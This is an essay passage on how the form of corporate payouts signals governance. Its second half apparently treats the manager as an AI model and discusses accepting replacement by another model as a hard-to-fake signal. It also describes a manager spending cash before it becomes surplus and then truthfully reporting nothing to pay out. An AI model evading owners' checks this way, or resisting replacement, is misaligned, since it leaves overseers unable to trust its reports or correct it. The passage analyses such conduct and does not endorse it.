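The form of a payout matters as well as its amount. Harford and colleagues found that firms with weaker governance preferred buying back shares to raising dividends, which would have committed them to future payouts. A firm with uneven profits may have good reason to do the same. But if profits are steady, a manager that makes one generous payment and resists regular ones has given up less control over the firm's cash than that payment suggests.

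Accepting replacement is also hard to fake, because a manager that hands over readable records and lets another model take charge for a week has given up control for that week. Regional accounts are hard to fake too, provided that someone independent checks them, because a manager can't publish true figures for a loss-making division and still hide the loss.

A manager could still spend the money before it became surplus, then truthfully report that there was nothing to pay out. An owner who asks for cash should therefore also check the return on what the firm bought in the year before the request.
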